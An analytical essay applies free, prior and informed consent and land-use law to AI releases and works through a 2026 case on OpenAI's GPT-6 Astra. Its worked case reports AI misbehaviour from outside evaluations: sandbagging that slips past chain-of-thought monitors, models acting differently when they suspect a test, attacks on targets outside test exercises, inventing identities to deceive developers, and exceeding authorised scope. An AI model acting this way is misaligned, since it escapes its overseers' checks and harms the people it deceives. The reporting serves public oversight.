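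*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Truthdig, says AI companies have never asked people whether they want chatbots or sought their views on AI. The second claim is too strong, because in 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to experiment with ways for the public to help set rules for how its models behave. But the company did not offer to let the public decide whether to release anything.

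### Whether familiarity brings approval

In the United States, approval of AI mostly hasn't risen as use has spread. It should have if using AI taught people to approve of it. The Pew Research Center found that about a third of adults had used ChatGPT by early 2025, roughly twice the share in mid-2023. Over the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life hardly changed, from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Truthdig cites a 2026 Pew report in which half were again more concerned than excited, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

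Other polls show opinion of AI moving in different directions. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. But a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that in 17 countries the researchers had also surveyed before ChatGPT, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it as more of them used it. Truthdig reports a Glassdoor survey in which the share of American employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%, though that comparison is weak because few people in 2019 had anything like today's chatbots in mind.

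Pollsters often find that users like AI more than non-users do, but keen people tend to try a technology first. Suppose 30% of a population use AI and 60% of them approve of it, while only 30% of the rest approve. Overall approval is 39%. Now suppose another 30% of the population start using it without changing their minds. Approval is now 45% among users and 30% among non-users, although using AI has not changed anyone's opinion and overall approval is still 39%.

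Researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or give access to a random group, to find out whether use changes opinions. These national polls do neither, but they suggest that a company cannot count on later approval to make up for consent it didn't seek beforehand.

People can also become better informed without using a product. Stanger describes how Taiwan's digital ministry brought together 447 randomly recruited citizens in 2024 to discuss scam advertisements that used deepfakes. Many began by favouring a rule that platforms must reveal how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points once they had considered the trade-offs. This weakens the claim that people can form an informed opinion of a product only by using it, though the example concerned a policy and doesn't show that people could judge a new AI model by discussion alone.

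### Hosted models and published weights

A company can cut off access to a model it offers only as a hosted service. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users too much. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted its research model and restricted researchers' access to it. Neither step could undo what the models had already done, but each could prevent it from happening again.

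A company that publishes the weights gives up this control. Suppose 1,000 people download a model and the company later asks them all to delete it. Even if each complied independently with 99% probability, the chance that no copy survived would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. In practice, many more people download popular models, and those who want to misuse a model are the least likely to delete it.

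The safeguards can also be removed after a model is published. Gade, Lermen and colleagues showed in *BadLlama* (2023) that they could remove the safety training from one of Meta's published models for less than $200. Some published models can run without a data centre that a government could shut down. Stanger notes that laptops due in autumn 2026 would have a chip able to run models with 120 billion weights, which she considers close to the most capable.

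In the earlier example of a two-phase project, agreeing to the first phase made sense only if people had a good chance of stopping the second. Once a model is published, people have almost no chance of stopping what comes next. People who agree to publication also agree to whatever strangers later do with the model, including training that makes it more capable, and withdrawing consent afterwards would protect hardly anyone.

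Publishing weights also has benefits that a hosted service can't match. Researchers can study the model closely, small companies don't depend on a supplier that may raise its prices or cut them off, and a community can adapt a model to its own language without sending its recordings to a foreign company. An Indigenous people might want published weights for the last reason, yet refuse to let its stories be used to train the model.

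A company can keep some of these benefits by publishing in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months, with the largest last, and watched for misuse between releases. It could not have recalled a published model, but it could have held back the next one. A consent rule could similarly require a separate decision on publication after a period of hosted use, when people know more about the model and can still keep its weights from spreading. They might reasonably accept the hosted service and refuse publication of the same model.

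## Renewing consent, waiting for it and withdrawing it

A company with permission to offer a model as a service may later claim that the permission also covers publishing the weights. Whether it does depends on the terms of the agreement. The Expert Mechanism's rule that a people decides again at each phase works only if the agreement identifies the phases and someone can tell when a new one has begun.

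### What an agreement has to specify

The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural projects, instructs staff who must obtain FPIC to make sure communities know a project's purpose and duration, who is likely to carry it out and by what procedures (IFAD, 2021). A community would usually agree first to discuss the idea, then help design the project before deciding on it. It can consent to the whole project or to one component. If a project combines irrigation with small loans, for example, the irrigation needs consent because it affects the community's land.

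IFAD also has a rule for projects where the borrower cannot identify the communities or activities at the design stage. The borrower writes the procedure for obtaining consent into the project manual and follows it during implementation. An AI developer that can't describe its future upgrades could likewise commit in advance to how it will ask for consent to them. The drawback is that the project starts spending money before some of the affected people have agreed.

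The International Plant Exchange Network's *Information on Prior Informed Consent (PIC)* proposes a procedure for botanic gardens that exchange plants, in which the provider of a plant consents only to the research project described in an attachment to the agreement. An AI agreement could work the same way. It might allow one company to train one model with at most 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including post-training, to test it without internet access, and to offer it as a service for 12 months. Publishing the weights or training a successor would need new consent.

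The agreement also needs a review date. For AI, it is better for consent to end on that date or when a capability trigger is reached, whichever comes first. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment has suggested renewal every one or three years, which seems sensible for a plantation, but at the recent rate of 14 points a year, the top score on Epoch's capability index would rise by 42 points in three years, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

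What happens by default at the review date also determines who has to act. If consent continues until the community withdraws it, the community has to organise a decision to get out, but if consent ends unless renewed, the developer has to come back and ask.

### When a project has changed enough

Forest Trends and Landesa, non-profits that work on forests and land rights, have published a ten-step consent protocol for carbon projects. It covers revisiting consent "when project terms or impacts change", according to Forest Trends' *New joint publication sets out practical guidance*. Including impacts is useful for AI because a model's effects can change without any action by the developer, for instance when users discover a new way to commit fraud with it.

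English planning law has long dealt with a similar question. A landowner needs permission for a "material change of use", a phrase the 1990 Act uses but doesn't define. *Change of use issues*, by the law firm Russell-Cooke, explains that whether a change is material is a matter of fact and degree in each case. The first step is to establish the property's current main use, and the next is to ask whether its character has changed significantly. The effects on neighbours count too, and a use that is incidental to the main one needs no permission.

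Under the planning test, a hospital that first uses a model to summarise letters and then lets it prescribe drugs has made a material change, even if the model is the same. A capability trigger would not cover this change. But the planning test would not cover a large improvement in a model that people go on using for the same purpose, so an agreement on AI probably needs both.

A project can also change because its owner's aims change. The *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources*, a treaty adopted in 2010, deals with this for plants, animals and microbes. A botanist who collects a plant for a university study may later want to sell a drug made from it, so the parties' agreement may include "terms on changes of intent, where applicable", as well as terms on later use by third parties. The Protocol also calls on states to simplify access for non-commercial research while taking account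 of such changes. But the clause is optional, and parties who leave it out will have to argue about a change after it happens.

Similar changes happen in AI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and created a for-profit arm in 2019. A people that had given recordings of its language to the laboratory for research would have wanted a clause covering that change.

The developer has an incentive to decide that its latest change is immaterial, so someone else should judge. German pollution law gives that decision to a public authority. According to the City of Bonn's *Installations in accordance with the Federal Immission Control Act*, the operator of a plant that needs a permit must tell the authority in writing about any change to the plant's location, nature or operation at least one month in advance. The authority then checks whether the change needs a permit. If the authority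 misses its deadline, federal law lets the operator go ahead. A consent rule would have to reverse that default, because FPIC requires explicit agreement and a community may be silent only because its council has not met.

AI companies change their models so often that officials could not keep up with the reports if every change had to be reported. The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) solved a similar problem for forestry projects that earn carbon credits. Foresters often have to depart from a project's original design, so the UNFCCC guidelines cover specified types of change that do not need the supervising board's prior approval. An AI agreement could similarly exempt security patches and price changes, and require the developer to report everything else.

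### Siting nuclear waste in Britain

The British government has written much of this into the rules for a single project, a geological disposal facility that would hold the country's most hazardous radioactive waste 200 to 1,000 metres underground. It will build the facility only where the local community is willing. Its *UK policy framework for managing radioactive substances and nuclear decommissioning* (2024) sets out the procedure. Nuclear Waste Services, which runs the search for a site, explains how the decisive vote works in *What is a Test of Public Support?* (2025).

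A community can withdraw from the search at any time until it holds a Test of Public Support, which may be a referendum, a formal consultation or a representative poll. Each community gets only one test. If the result is negative, the search there ends. If it is positive, Nuclear Waste Services may apply for permission to build and the community can no longer withdraw, though residents can still comment during planning and licensing.

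The government estimates 15 to 20 years of technical work to choose a site, about 10 more to build the first vaults, and over a century of construction and operation. Most of the people who will live near the facility will therefore never have a vote on it. The nuclear regulator can set "hold points" during construction that the builder may not pass without its consent, but these concern safety. Some finality is reasonable, since a half-filled facility that a later vote could close would be of little use. This argument for finality is weaker for an AI service that a company can switch off.

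The procedure's best feature is that the local authorities choose when to hold the test. Because a positive vote ends the right to withdraw, a community does best to vote late, when it knows the most. Nuclear Waste Services may drill deep boreholes without a test, though it needs planning permission and environmental permits. The community can therefore find out what is under its land before it commits itself. The AI equivalent would be to let a company test a model in isolation and hold the vote before the model is first used outside the company.

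Where a county and a district council both take part, both must agree before the community can withdraw or hold the test. If they disagree, the community can do neither. Either council can still quit the partnership, but this removes an area from the search only if no other participating council represents the people there. A rule for AI would need to say what happens when representatives disagree, and the cautious answer is that the project waits.

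Communities have used the right to withdraw. East Riding of Yorkshire's council pulled out in early 2024, about a month after the proposal for its area became public. Lincolnshire County Council did not end the search in its area until 2025, though it had begun in 2021. PoliticsHome's *The future of radioactive waste disposal in the UK* reports that the search is continuing with two partnerships in Cumbria. Some communities may stay in longer than they would like because the government pays for local projects during the search. If a community leaves, it receives only the money already committed for that financial year.

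### How long people take to decide

*Real local choice*, a post on the website of the UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, tells communities that informed consent matters more than a quick decision. Canada followed that approach, and choosing a site for its nuclear waste took 14 and a half years. Its waste organisation invited communities to come forward in May 2010, and 22 did. In November 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario, after the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to continue. In their guide for Oxfam Australia, Hill and colleagues also warn that FPIC negotiations "can take a number of years".

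Nuclear waste can stay in storage while people deliberate, but AI keeps improving. METR originally estimated in 2025 that its time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, doubled about every seven months. Anthropic put the more recent doubling time at roughly four months. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a deliberation of *t* months. If a people spent twelve months deliberating about systems able to do a day's work, systems would be able to do eight days' work by the end at the faster rate and about 3.3 days' work at the slower one.

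The table applies the formula to citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear evidence and make recommendations.

| Process | Length in months | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| French convention on the end of life, 2022–23 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| French convention on climate, 2019–20 | 9 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, 2004 | 11 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
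| Ireland, from the assembly's first meeting to the abortion referendum, 2016–18 | 19 | 27 | 6.6 |

These lengths exclude the time needed to set up each assembly and, except in Ireland, to act on the result. Two years after the end-of-life convention reported, France still had no law on the subject.

How much the growth matters depends on what the people are deciding. Irish voters could decide whether abortion should be legal without knowing what medicine would be able to do the following year. Similarly, an answer to whether anyone should build superintelligence may stay valid for years, so long deliberation suits that question much better than the question of whether a particular model is safe to connect to the internet, where an answer may go out of date within months.

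### Three ways to make time

The developer can stop while the people decide. German cities impose a similar pause on landowners. While Bonn is preparing a development plan for an area, it can adopt a "change ban" that forbids building there or making changes that raise a property's value, unless the work fits the new plan (City of Bonn's *Change ban*). Federal law limits a ban to two years, with possible extensions, and owners can claim compensation if it lasts more than four years.

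A standstill protects the people's choice best, but it is expensive. In the earlier example, 25,000 chips are reserved for a 90-day run. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the run costs $108 million, and leaving the chips idle for a year would cost $438 million. In practice the developer would rent them out or use them for permitted work, so most of the loss would come from delayed products and any benefits they would have brought.

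If research continues during the halt, the people could also end up voting on a more powerful model than the one the developer first described. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, then after twelve months the planned run of 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could achieve what would have taken 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the talks began. The agreement would therefore have to limit the model's expected abilities as well as its compute, or the standstill would have to cover some research too.

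A standstill also needs a deadline, or opponents could block a project forever by never finishing the talks. But if the project may go ahead once the deadline passes, the developer can wait it out, and the consent is no longer free. German compensation law suggests a better arrangement, in which the standstill continues past the deadline but the public starts compensating the developer for it.

**Consent to a ceiling.** People can agree in advance to all progress up to a certain level. Development continues during the next talks if they start early enough. If a deliberation takes twelve months and the record on Epoch's index rises by 14 points in that time, the talks have to start when the record is 14 points below the ceiling. With a ceiling 20 points above today's record, the record would reach it after about 17 months, so the next talks would have to begin after five months, and the people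 would spend twelve of every 17 months deliberating.

A higher ceiling would give them more time between decisions. At 40 points, they would have almost three years, but they would also have agreed, without seeing the results, to about as much progress as separates GPT-4 from Astra. A ceiling therefore saves the developer time by making the consent less informed. It also needs a safety margin, because capability sometimes jumps.

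A standing body can decide faster because its members already know the subject. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its members are selected by lot and serve for 18 months, though the council mostly chooses topics for larger assemblies. A similar body that followed AI full time might judge a proposed scale-up in six weeks, during which task length would grow by a factor of about 1.3 at the faster rate.

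Using a small group to decide faster sacrifices some accuracy, because the group may not reflect the public. Suppose 55% of the public would refuse a project if they were well informed. A random group of 100 would still have a majority in favour about 13% of the time. Requiring a two-thirds majority makes this mistake almost impossible, but then a project that 60% of the public wants would pass only about 9% of the time. Members who serve for long may also grow close to the companies whose engineers brief them every month. A body like this cannot speed up the consent of an Indigenous people, which has a right to its own procedure, however slow.

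The three remedies combine fairly well. The whole public could take a year or two to decide on the aim and set a modest ceiling, and a standing body could rule on the steps below it. Anything above the ceiling would wait for the next public decision. The process would still be slow by the standards of AI companies, but the halts would be rare and predictable.

### If others carry on

The main objection to a standstill is that it binds only the developers who respect it. If one company stops for twelve months while a rival continues, the rival's systems may end up able to do tasks eight times as long. The people would then receive the technology anyway, from a careless developer instead of a careful one.

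The objection about competition is weaker when the developer has a lead, since a company that is eight months ahead can wait six months and still be first. Competition is a more serious problem for AI than for land projects such as mines. A people can refuse every mining company that wants the same ore, but the public of one country cannot refuse a model that a foreign company trains abroad.

People can make their decision conditional on what others do. For example, they could refuse to allow training above a certain level while the leading foreign developers stay below it, and promise to reconsider if one passes it. Each developer would then know that breaking the limit might free its rivals to do the same. Some American states have used a similar condition in their agreement to elect the president by national popular vote, which takes effect only when states with a majority of the electoral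 votes have joined.

A pause can give an advantage to the side that prepares for its end, as happened with nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. France had not joined them, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960. After preparing in secret, the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and carried out dozens of tests within about two months. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test. The pause had lasted almost three years, which would be long enough for most public deliberations.

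A conditional refusal therefore needs inspectors who can tell whether others are complying. It also shouldn't end at the first violation. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. A condition that one small company could break by training a mediocre model would let the least careful developer decide when the refusal ends. It would be better to end the refusal only if a rival passes the dangerous level.

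Even then, the company could not treat the rival's progress as the people's consent. The rival's action would only give the people a reason to reconsider. They might decide that they want their own country's company to catch up, or that a second dangerous system would make things worse.

### What withdrawal could still undo

EU data protection law lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that this right has little effect in AI training, because even retraining the whole model may leave traces of a person's data. Companies that build on the model often have no access to the original data, so they cannot go back to the people concerned. Pistilli and Trevelin discuss individuals and their data, but a community that withdraws its consent to a whole project faces the same difficulty only at some stages.

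While a project is still being planned, withdrawing consent can undo nearly everything. When Yorkshire withdrew from the waste search, the work lost was some meetings and studies. The same would be true of a training run that had only a budget and a booking for chips.

A data centre is harder to undo, but refusal is possible even after the building is finished. Austria completed a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, and in November 1978 its voters rejected the start of operations by 50.5% to 49.5%. The plant never produced nuclear power. The Aarhus Committee feared that completion ends the discussion, and it usually does, though Austria is a rare exception. A community that withdraws consent for a data centre may be able to end the centre's demand for water and power, but it can't recover the water already used, and the lenders will still expect repayment. Companies usually write off servers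 after five or six years, so the replacement of the chips would be a natural time to renew consent, when the operator has to decide whether to invest again.

A company can switch off a model that it runs as a service, but by then some people will depend on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after many users protested. The model's output also remains after withdrawal. Its code may run in thousands of programs, and its answers may be in its successor's training data. An agreement could partly address this by requiring the company to record which models it trains on that output, so that withdrawal could extend to the successor. The agreement has to include this condition from the start, since nobody can reconstruct the records later.

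Once a company publishes the weights, withdrawal achieves almost nothing, because it can't recall the copies.

Knowledge is the last stage and the hardest to undo, although it isn't entirely permanent. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building a bomb takes skills that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. If a generation of designers retired without successors, others would have to reinvent much of the craft. The American weapons programme later had a small version of this problem with a warhead material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of how to make the material, most of the people who knew had left, and relearning the process took years.

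AI research also involves tacit skills, such as knowing why a large training run is going wrong. But AI researchers publish far more of their methods than bomb designers do, and much of the craft is in computer code that anyone with a copy can run. If a public ended an AI programme and no other country continued the work, the expertise might fade over a decade or two. It would be unwise to agree to a research programme in the hope that its results could later be forgotten.

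### Being asked too often

People also tire of being asked to renew their consent frequently. Europeans who dismiss cookie notices several times a day, for example, technically make a choice about their data each time, but few read what they are choosing.

In the 21 months between o1 and Astra, the 5-point cumulative rule would have required four decisions. If each had taken twelve months, people would often have had to consider two or three models at once. This would be hardest for small communities. Some First Nations in Canada already receive hundreds of consultation requests a year about roads, pipelines and logging, and have only a few overworked staff to answer them.

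Swiss experience gives some reassurance that people can cope with frequent votes. Swiss citizens vote on national questions up to four times a year, and turnout is usually somewhat below half. In *The Underexplored Species* (2016), a study of voting records from Geneva, Sciarini, Cappelletti and colleagues found that many citizens vote only sometimes, choosing the votes that matter to them. That is tolerable as long as the important votes are easy to recognise. A developer could make that difficult by scheduling a significant upgrade among several trivial ones.

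If consent renews itself unless people object, developers gain from asking often and in dull language, because tired people don't object. If consent instead lapses unless people renew it, developers have a reason to ask rarely, explain clearly and pay for the community's advisers. This rule will sometimes stop a harmless project because nobody found time to approve it, but developers can usually prevent that by asking earlier.

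## A worked case: was anyone's consent prior to GPT-6 Astra?

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test of rules for timing consent because OpenAI published a dated account of the weeks before its release on 3 September 2026. In it, OpenAI mentions no request for agreement from anyone outside the company, so strictly speaking nobody's consent was prior to Astra. It is still worth working out when OpenAI could have asked and received an answer in time, because this differs a good deal between decisions.

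### Seven questions

Anyone judging whether consent came in time can work through these questions:

1. Which decision was at stake? The judge has to name one and, if possible, its date.
2. Was refusal still possible? A refusal has to be able to stop the step in practice.
3. What did the developer know, and what had it disclosed? People can only weigh what they have heard about before they answer.
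4. Who outside the company could say no? If nobody could, the most that took place was consultation.
5. Did an earlier agreement already cover the step? If it did, and nothing important had changed, no new consent was due.
6. Was there time to decide? The people concerned need long enough to follow their own procedure.
7. Could anyone undo the step? The harder it is to reverse, the less a later chance to object is worth.

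If refusal was impossible, or if nobody outside the developer could refuse, there was no prior consent, whatever the other answers are. If an earlier agreement covers the step, the developer had prior consent. The remaining questions are mostly matters of degree. The list combines tests from land, environmental and planning law, and no court or regulator applies it to AI.

### What OpenAI decided in August

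Late on 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. The main decisions followed within four weeks.

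| Date (2026) | What OpenAI decided | What outsiders saw |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced the possible Critical level and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | A public post, with a promise that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (RL) and kept its largest planned RL run on hold | A public post and a press briefing |
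| 28 August | Restarted a large RL run for future versions of Astra | OpenAI disclosed the restart on 1 September |
| 1 September | Placed Astra at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release | A public post with some test results |
| 3 September | Began the release, with advanced cyber work limited at first to a small group of testers | A long safety report, including findings from outside testers |

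OpenAI describes all five as its own decisions. It invited government agencies to test Astra, which is different from asking them to approve it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report in the last row, the company's leadership considered a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group and decided the safeguards were sufficient for release.

Product work, most deployment and most research continued during the August pause, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives three reasons for the pause: its models' attack on Hugging Face, the early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in the company's internal research. It describes the two-week pause in the past tense, so outsiders probably learned of it when it was over or nearly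 over.

### Applying the questions to the release

Release is the easiest step to put a date on, but consent to it was probably due before 1 September, two days before the release itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, already stated that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk for release and that the company planned to make the model available soon.

The public first heard of a possible Critical model on 7 August, 25 days before OpenAI declared it fit for release. The shortest of the citizens' assemblies discussed earlier took four months, and even a hypothetical standing body that followed AI full time would have needed six weeks. No earlier agreement covered the step either, because the public had never agreed to any of OpenAI's models.

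People asked for consent in those 25 days would also have lacked some of the most important information. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by having other models read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. On 1 September the company described this monitoring as one of Astra's protections and called Astra its most aligned model to date. It waited until release day to disclose, in its *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

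The system card is worrying for anyone who wants to base consent on tests. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly in an evaluation and hide it, their monitors mostly failed to detect it. The researchers concluded that they "would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if the model tried this on its own, though they had no evidence that it had. A capability trigger depends on the model trying its best in the test, and OpenAI admitted that it might not be able to tell whether the model was doing so.

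OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. This resembles a stopping rule that people could make a condition of their consent, but OpenAI did not publish the limit. On 9 September, six days after release, it expanded its explanation of why finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

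Reversibility is the most favourable answer for OpenAI, since Astra is a hosted service. But OpenAI acknowledges that its monitor runs while the model works and may intervene only after a harmful action.

### OpenAI's best case

OpenAI announced its finding about Astra within a day of reaching it, before it was sure, and then slowed down. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, doubts that one company can change much by slowing down alone. But in eWeek's account he also says that slowing down "worsens your positioning in the race", so companies don't do it lightly. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research institute, thought the move broadly fitted OpenAI's published framework.

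OpenAI also held back a substantial part of the model's ability. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a trial attack that proves a software flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen Daybreak Blue later, so a bad early result could have stopped the expansion.

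There is good evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's work and counted actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. Its monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose the hardest problems and planted a target outside the assigned task to make cheating attractive. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55% of cases, and Astra never did.

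Several outside groups also tested the model before release. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not succeed against any of the fully hardened targets. OpenAI published this result and less flattering ones in the same report.

All of this is a strong defence against a charge of recklessness, but it has little bearing on consent, because a company can make a decision carefully without ever giving other people a chance to refuse it.

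### The critics' case

Several of the critics' complaints about testing also apply to consent. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra. The model's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this suspicion and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned.

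The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had limited time. It simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project or by inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the systems were simulated, and the institute doesn't know how much this affected its behaviour, so it is unclear whether the 12% rate would carry over to real systems. Even so, people deciding about Astra would surely have wanted to know about this result before the release.

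Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model comes too late, partly because many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A rule requiring consent only before release has the same weakness.

People close to the work were still revising their views in August. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the labs had found the problem of models acting outside their limits "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). That would have been a good reason to give the public more time.

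The critics' case is weaker if they suggest that the August halts were for show. OpenAI changed its controls and kept its largest run on hold for longer than the first two weeks. But it also chose the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Pachocki, in an 18 August briefing, spoke of urgency to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. A company that expects rivals to catch up has a reason to keep its own halts short.

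### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This bears on whether refusal was possible, because the Aarhus Committee gave little weight to a power to refuse that nobody ever uses. OpenAI has now refused to release a finished model a few weeks before the planned date. So commercial pressure at the end of a project, though probably strong, is not always decisive, and consent sought just before a release can still be meaningful.

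However, OpenAI refused 6.1 because of its own tests. The case doesn't show that it would have dropped the model over outsiders' objections, especially if the model had passed those tests. Version 6.2 also followed within months, so a public that had refused 6.1 would have had to decide again on 6.2.

### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI has since let more outsiders see its work, and the first of them were there while it was making its decisions about Astra. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers were always accompanied and used devices that never left the building. They studied the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's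 actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, seven weeks after Astra's release. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary, and the two outside groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed. The groups therefore knew a good deal about OpenAI's monitoring before the public did, but could act on it only by telling the company.

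In September Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Under the agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November, each assessor gets only "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what the assessor needs. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that this falls short of Altman's promise, and he suspects that OpenAI is retreating from it. He grants that the agreements may satisfy the looser White House accord that OpenAI signed later in September.

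Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how its team will look for signs in training, evaluations and internal use that models undermine their own or their successors' alignment. Apollo may explain publicly what it could not examine, with more freedom than METR and Redwood had in the summer. None of the four assessors can stop a run.

Evaluators without a veto can still make consent better informed if somebody else has the power to refuse. But Apollo's work will last four months, and in the four months before it began, OpenAI discovered Astra's abilities and replaced the model. Unless the evaluators report as they go, they will probably describe systems that people already use.

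### How the verdict changes with the consent point

If OpenAI had been willing to ask, the chance of a timely answer would have depended on the decision it asked about.

| Decision | When consent was due | Could people have answered in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Training Astra | OpenAI has not published the date | Not without advance notice |
| First internal use | Before 7 August | Not without advance notice |
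| Further internal work after the Critical warning | 7 August | Only if OpenAI had stopped all work on Astra |
| Restart of the large RL run | Before 28 August | Yes, if OpenAI had kept the run on hold |
| Release | Before 1 September | Only if OpenAI had delayed it |
| Wider access to advanced cyber abilities | Before each expansion | Yes |

The case that consent was prior is weakest for training, because Astra already existed by the time the public heard about its abilities. OpenAI might cite *Wells* to argue that it could not have known in advance that Astra would reach the Critical level. But it had treated a model as High in February and had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since, so it could at least have foreseen the possibility.

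Internal use is nearly as bad. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls, so some work on Astra had gone on without them. It has since added an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. Either could serve as a dated consent point for a future model.

At the time of the restart, the run was already on hold, the public had known this for ten days, and the decision concerned models that did not yet exist. A refusal then would have come too late for Astra but in time for its successors. Waiting would mainly have affected OpenAI, by delaying research and perhaps leaving chips idle. It is unclear whether the run had already begun. Help Net Security quotes OpenAI calling it "our largest planned frontier RL run" in August, while in September the company wrote that it had "restarted" the run. If training had already started,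 consent on 28 August would have been prior to the next stage of the run but too late for the first.

The harm test is the most favorable to OpenAI. Astra was a hosted model and its most dangerous abilities were open to only a few users, so in September consent could still have been obtained before each widening of access. Anyone who relies on this test still has to trust OpenAI's internal containment.

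Consent to the release would not have covered every later use either. On 29 September OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and can keep working through a user's email, messages and other connected tools. The underlying model was the same, so a rule based on compute or a capability index score would not have required a new decision. But under the planning lawyer's test, turning a model that answers requests into one that acts unprompted for long periods looks like a material change of use. OpenAI evidently thought the change mattered for safety, because it ran new evaluations of how the agents behave over time.

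For Indigenous peoples, who hold the full right to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), the first decision to check is data collection. OpenAI says only that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. A people cannot tell from this whether its stories or language are in the model, so it cannot answer even the first of the seven questions.
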